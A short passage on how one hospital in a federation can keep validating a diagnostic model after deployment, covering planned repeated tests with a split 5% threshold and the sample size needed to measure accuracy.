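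C can also keep testing after it starts using the model, since every new patient with a confirmed diagnosis is another test record. The hospitals should set the dates of these later tests in advance and divide the 5% threshold among them, because repeated testing also produces false alarms. Measuring C's accuracy to within five percentage points takes about 300 patients. If C sees 100 suitable patients a year, collecting enough records will take three years, and the federation may well have replaced the model by then.
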